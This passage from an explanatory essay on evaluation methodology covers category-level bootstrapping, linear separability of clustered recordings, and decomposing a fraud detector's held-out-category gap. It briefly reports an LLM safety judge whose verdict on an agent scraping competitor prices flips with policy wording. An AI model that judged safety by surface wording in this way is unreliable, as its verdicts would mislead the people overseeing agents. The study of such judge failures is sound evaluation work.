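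An evaluator can get a reliable interval by resampling categories. With six kinds of fraud, a program draws six at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every email of each kind it draws, calculates the average recall, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. Resampling individual emails would leave the mix of kinds almost unchanged and make the interval much too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also resamples whole clusters rather than single rows.

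Extra training runs don't count as extra categories either. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) corrects an earlier draft that treated fifteen runs as independent observations, although the runs shared students. Some of the resulting intervals were as narrow as ±0.001. The corrected version resamples students.

With few categories, even the corrected method gives intervals that are too narrow. For an average over six categories, the bootstrap interval described above is typically about 30% narrower than the standard *t* interval. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a statistical guide, reports that a bootstrap designed for clustered data also tends to get worse as the clusters become fewer and more uneven. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from five datasets and attributes this to the datasets'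 similarity. With so few categories, a list of all the scores is more informative than an interval.

### When a classifier can memorise whole groups

Shulman also worked out when a classifier can pass a random split by recognising groups alone. Public collections of drone signals contain a few long recordings cut into many short segments. Segments from the same recording share a label and have similar background interference, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

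Suppose that the interference is so distinctive that each recording's segments form a tight cluster. A linear classifier can memorise the recordings if some flat boundary puts every cluster on the correct side. Shulman uses a theorem by Thomas Cover to calculate how likely this is. For *N* clusters at random positions in *p* dimensions, with labels unrelated to the positions, the probability that a boundary through the origin separates them is

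*C*(*N*, *p*) = 2^(1 − *N*) × [sum over *k* from 0 to *p* − 1 of (*N* − 1 choose *k*)].

This equals the probability of getting at most *p* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 16 recordings and 8 dimensions, it is the probability of at most 7 heads in 15 tosses, which is exactly one half because 7 or fewer heads are as likely as 8 or more. With 8 recordings the probability is 1, and with 32 it is about 0.002.

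Under the formula, separation is still almost certain when the recordings first outnumber the dimensions, and its probability falls to 50% when there are twice as many recordings as dimensions. Shulman describes memorisation as failing once the recordings outnumber the dimensions, which is too early. With the 19 dimensions of interference in Shulman's simulation, 32 recordings would still be separable about 86% of the time.

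In the simulation, no classifier could be more than about 65% accurate on new recordings. With 16 recordings and strong interference, a random forest scored 100% on the random split and about 50% on new recordings. With 64 recordings and weaker interference, the forest, which is not limited to flat boundaries, still scored 97% on the random split.

The same thing happened with real signals from two drone models, with four recordings of each. F1 was 0.74 on a random split and 0.46, about chance, on withheld recordings. Shulman gives a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the second figure, but that interval comes from resampling predictions for individual segments. With only eight recordings, the real uncertainty is much larger.

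Withholding a recording splits the data by source, but the theory applies to any groups whose members share a label, including kinds of fraud. Language-model activations often have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe could separate a few dozen tight clusters of prompts whatever their labels.

### A lookup table that passes a random split

A program can also pass a random split without recognising any group or stored example. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Adding on paper requires only 200 local rules, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry (10 × 10 × 2). Each rule gives the digit to write and the carry to pass on.

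A lookup table built from a random 80% of the sums solved the other 20% perfectly, because the 80% contained every rule needed. The table scored zero when Shintani withheld particular pairs of final digits, or particular combinations of tens digits and carries. When the split withheld one order of the numbers, the table scored 9%, but it scored 100% if it could also swap the numbers.

A complete table would be a correct method of addition for numbers of any length, so using one is not a fault. But the random split cannot show whether a model has learned anything beyond the local rules. The zeros on the other splits show that they block this particular strategy, because the table lacks entries that the test requires.

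Shintani also trained small language models on all the two-digit sums. One got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when the same numbers had an extra zero in front, as in "049+007". The sums and digit rules were the same as in training, so the new layout alone caused the drop. If the test had used only larger numbers, the drop could have come from the layout, the arithmetic or both.

### From a gap to memorisation

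Suppose the fraud detector scores 0.95 on a random split, and 0.70 on fake invoices after the company removes them from the training data. To conclude that memorised triggers caused the gap, the company has to make six assumptions.

| Premise | Rival cause if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices are no harder than other frauds | A harder category | Score them with a detector that trained on other fake invoices |
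| The remaining training data is sufficient | Less training data | Remove the same number of other frauds instead |
| The threshold and the share of fraud affect both tests equally | A shifted threshold or base rate | Compare AUCs, and use the same share of fraud in both tests |
| The labels are equally reliable | Wrong labels | Check a sample by hand |
| Other frauds share learnable signs of fraud with fake invoices | No shared structure | See whether people or other methods succeed with the same training data |
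| The removed examples had supplied a trigger | Useful knowledge about invoices | Remove or replace the suspected trigger |

As with the new malware families in EMBER2024, a change in the base rate can lower a score even if the detector works equally well on each class. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that is trained while pneumonia is rare and becomes less accurate when the disease spreads. Wrong labels also lower the score. If a tenth of the labels in the withheld category are wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90.

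The hardest premise to check is that the held-out label shares structure with the training labels. If fake invoices differ from genuine ones only in the bank account number, the other eleven kinds of fraud may contain nothing that would help a classifier detect them. One method that succeeds with the same training data shows that there was something to learn. Failure by several methods is weaker evidence that there wasn't, since a better method might exist.

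Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to separate some of these causes without retraining. Let *P* be the training data, *Q* the new data, and *S* a set of inputs that are common in both. Write *L*ₚ(*S*) for the model's average error on *S* when the labels follow the pattern in *P*, and define the other terms in the same way. Then

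*L*_Q(*Q*) − *L*ₚ(*P*) = [*L*ₚ(*S*) − *L*ₚ(*P*)] + [*L*_Q(*S*) − *L*ₚ(*S*)] + [*L*_Q(*Q*) − *L*_Q(*S*)].

Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia. It is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already inaccurate in West Virginia. The second is large if similar people have different chances of employment in the two states. The third is large if Maryland has many people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia. To estimate *S*, Cai and colleagues train another classifier to predict which state a person is from, and give the most weight to people whose state it cannot determine.

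In a held-out-label split, few of the withheld examples may resemble the training data. Most of the gap could then fall into the third bracket. A gap there shows that the model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't explain why.

### Dividing the gap

If the company can retrain the detector, it can measure several of the causes directly. The last three rows of this table use the same test emails, all fake invoices that were never in training.

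| Training data | Test data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All kinds of fraud | 0.95 |
| Everything | Fake invoices | 0.85 |
| An equal number of other frauds removed | Fake invoices | 0.83 |
| Fake invoices removed | Fake invoices | 0.70 |

The gap of 0.25 then divides into three parts:

0.95 − 0.70 = (0.95 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.83) + (0.83 − 0.70) = 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.13.

Of the 0.25 gap, 0.10 arises because fake invoices are harder to detect than the average fraud, even when the detector has trained on them. Another 0.02 comes from having less training data, and the remaining 0.13 comes from losing exposure to fake invoices. The company can therefore attribute at most 0.13 to memorisation, about half of the gap.

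For the third row, the company should remove only fraudulent emails, so that the share of fraud in training matches the fourth row. It should also repeat the removal with different random choices, because a difference of 0.02 could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

Kim and colleagues made this comparison with one person's brain scans. They measured recall as the share of animals in the original pictures that also appeared in the reconstructions. Recall was 0.462 after training on all 9,000 pictures, 0.456 after they removed 1,934 pictures without animals, and 0.015 after they instead removed the 1,934 pictures with animals. Lack of exposure to animals therefore caused nearly all of the drop, at least for this person and category. They could not do the same for pictures of people, because they would have had to remove 4,636 pictures without people and only 4,364 existed.

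Random assignment can better separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, pairs documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then uses a coin toss to choose which one goes into training. An evaluator with enough categories could likewise pair similar categories and withhold one from each pair at random.

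### Testing for the trigger itself

The exposure figure of 0.13 shows that training on fake invoices helped the detector catch other fake invoices, but not how. The detector may have memorised a phrase that happened to recur in the company's collection, or it may have learned that a sudden change of bank account is suspicious, which would help it catch fake invoices from anywhere. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of a medical image collection, compares the effects of removing nearby and more distant training images, and states that the comparison does not identify memorisation.

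Kim and colleagues learned more about what the missing pictures had contributed by using a second program to predict the brain's response to new pictures, then adding those pictures and predicted responses to the training data. The table gives the average recall for one person when the researchers withheld each of twelve categories in turn.

| Added to the training data | Recall on the withheld category |
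|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.080 |
| Pictures from other categories, with their predicted responses | 0.088 |
| Pictures from the withheld category, with responses to other pictures | 0.122 |
| Pictures from the withheld category, with their predicted responses | 0.301 |
| Real scans for the withheld category | 0.423 |

Extra data made almost no difference, and including the category among the target pictures helped only a little. The improvement came mostly from examples that correctly linked responses to pictures. This rules out some explanations of the exposure effect, but the program could still have learned something narrow from those links.

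A trigger-only baseline tests a suspected trigger more directly. The evaluator trains a classifier on the trigger alone, as Levy and colleagues did with the second word. A high score shows that the trigger is enough to score well on the random split, though the full classifier may be using something else.

Trigger substitution tests the full classifier. The evaluator replaces the trigger without changing the correct label, or keeps the trigger and changes the label, as Wang and colleagues did when they rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example of the first method. A language model judged an AI agent that had collected a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms. The model labelled this unsafe when the policy used the words "must not", and safe when the policy used "is prohibited from". The paper suggests that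 the model had memorised policy templates. One changed verdict is weak evidence because language models can answer the same prompt differently, so the evaluator should also measure how often the verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

Another option is to write test examples without the trigger. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) does this with short passages that convey an emotion without emotional keywords. It tests them with two programs that count words from emotion lists and one classifier that uses context. All three detected emotion in 90 ordinary passages that contained keywords, but only the classifier rated the keyword-free passages as more emotional than matching neutral ones. The ordinary passages were a necessary control because a program that never detected emotion would make any passage look free of keywords.

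In the fraud example, suppose the suspected trigger is the phrase "updated remittance details". If the phrase explains the whole exposure effect, deleting it from the test invoices should lower the third score in the table from 0.83 to about 0.70 and hardly affect the detector trained without fake invoices. If the score falls only to 0.80, most of the exposure effect came from something else. That could be another trigger, since several features can carry the same information. For example, when Fomin removed 14 suspected shortcuts from a prompt classifier, its average performance on new datasets stayed almost the same.

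### What a small gap leaves open

An easy category can hide the effect of removing it from training. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on a random split and 0.98 on one unusually easy category, then 0.88 on that category after it is removed from training. The gap between the random-split and held-out scores is only 0.02, but removing the category lowered the detector's score on it by 0.10.

A few successes are also weak evidence about categories in general. Suppose a detector does well on all six withheld kinds of fraud, and the six are a random sample of the kinds it will encounter. If it would fail on 39% of all kinds, the chance of six successes would still be 0.61⁶, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 39%. With 20 successes out of 20, the limit falls to 14%. New kinds of fraud are not a random sample of the old ones, so the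 real uncertainty is greater.

Pretraining may also have exposed the detector to the withheld category, or the detector may rely on a shortcut that every category shares. In the tests on AI agents, for instance, TabPFN did well on withheld attack families but much worse when the agent ran in different software. To find such a shortcut, an evaluator has to change the source or the software as well as the category.
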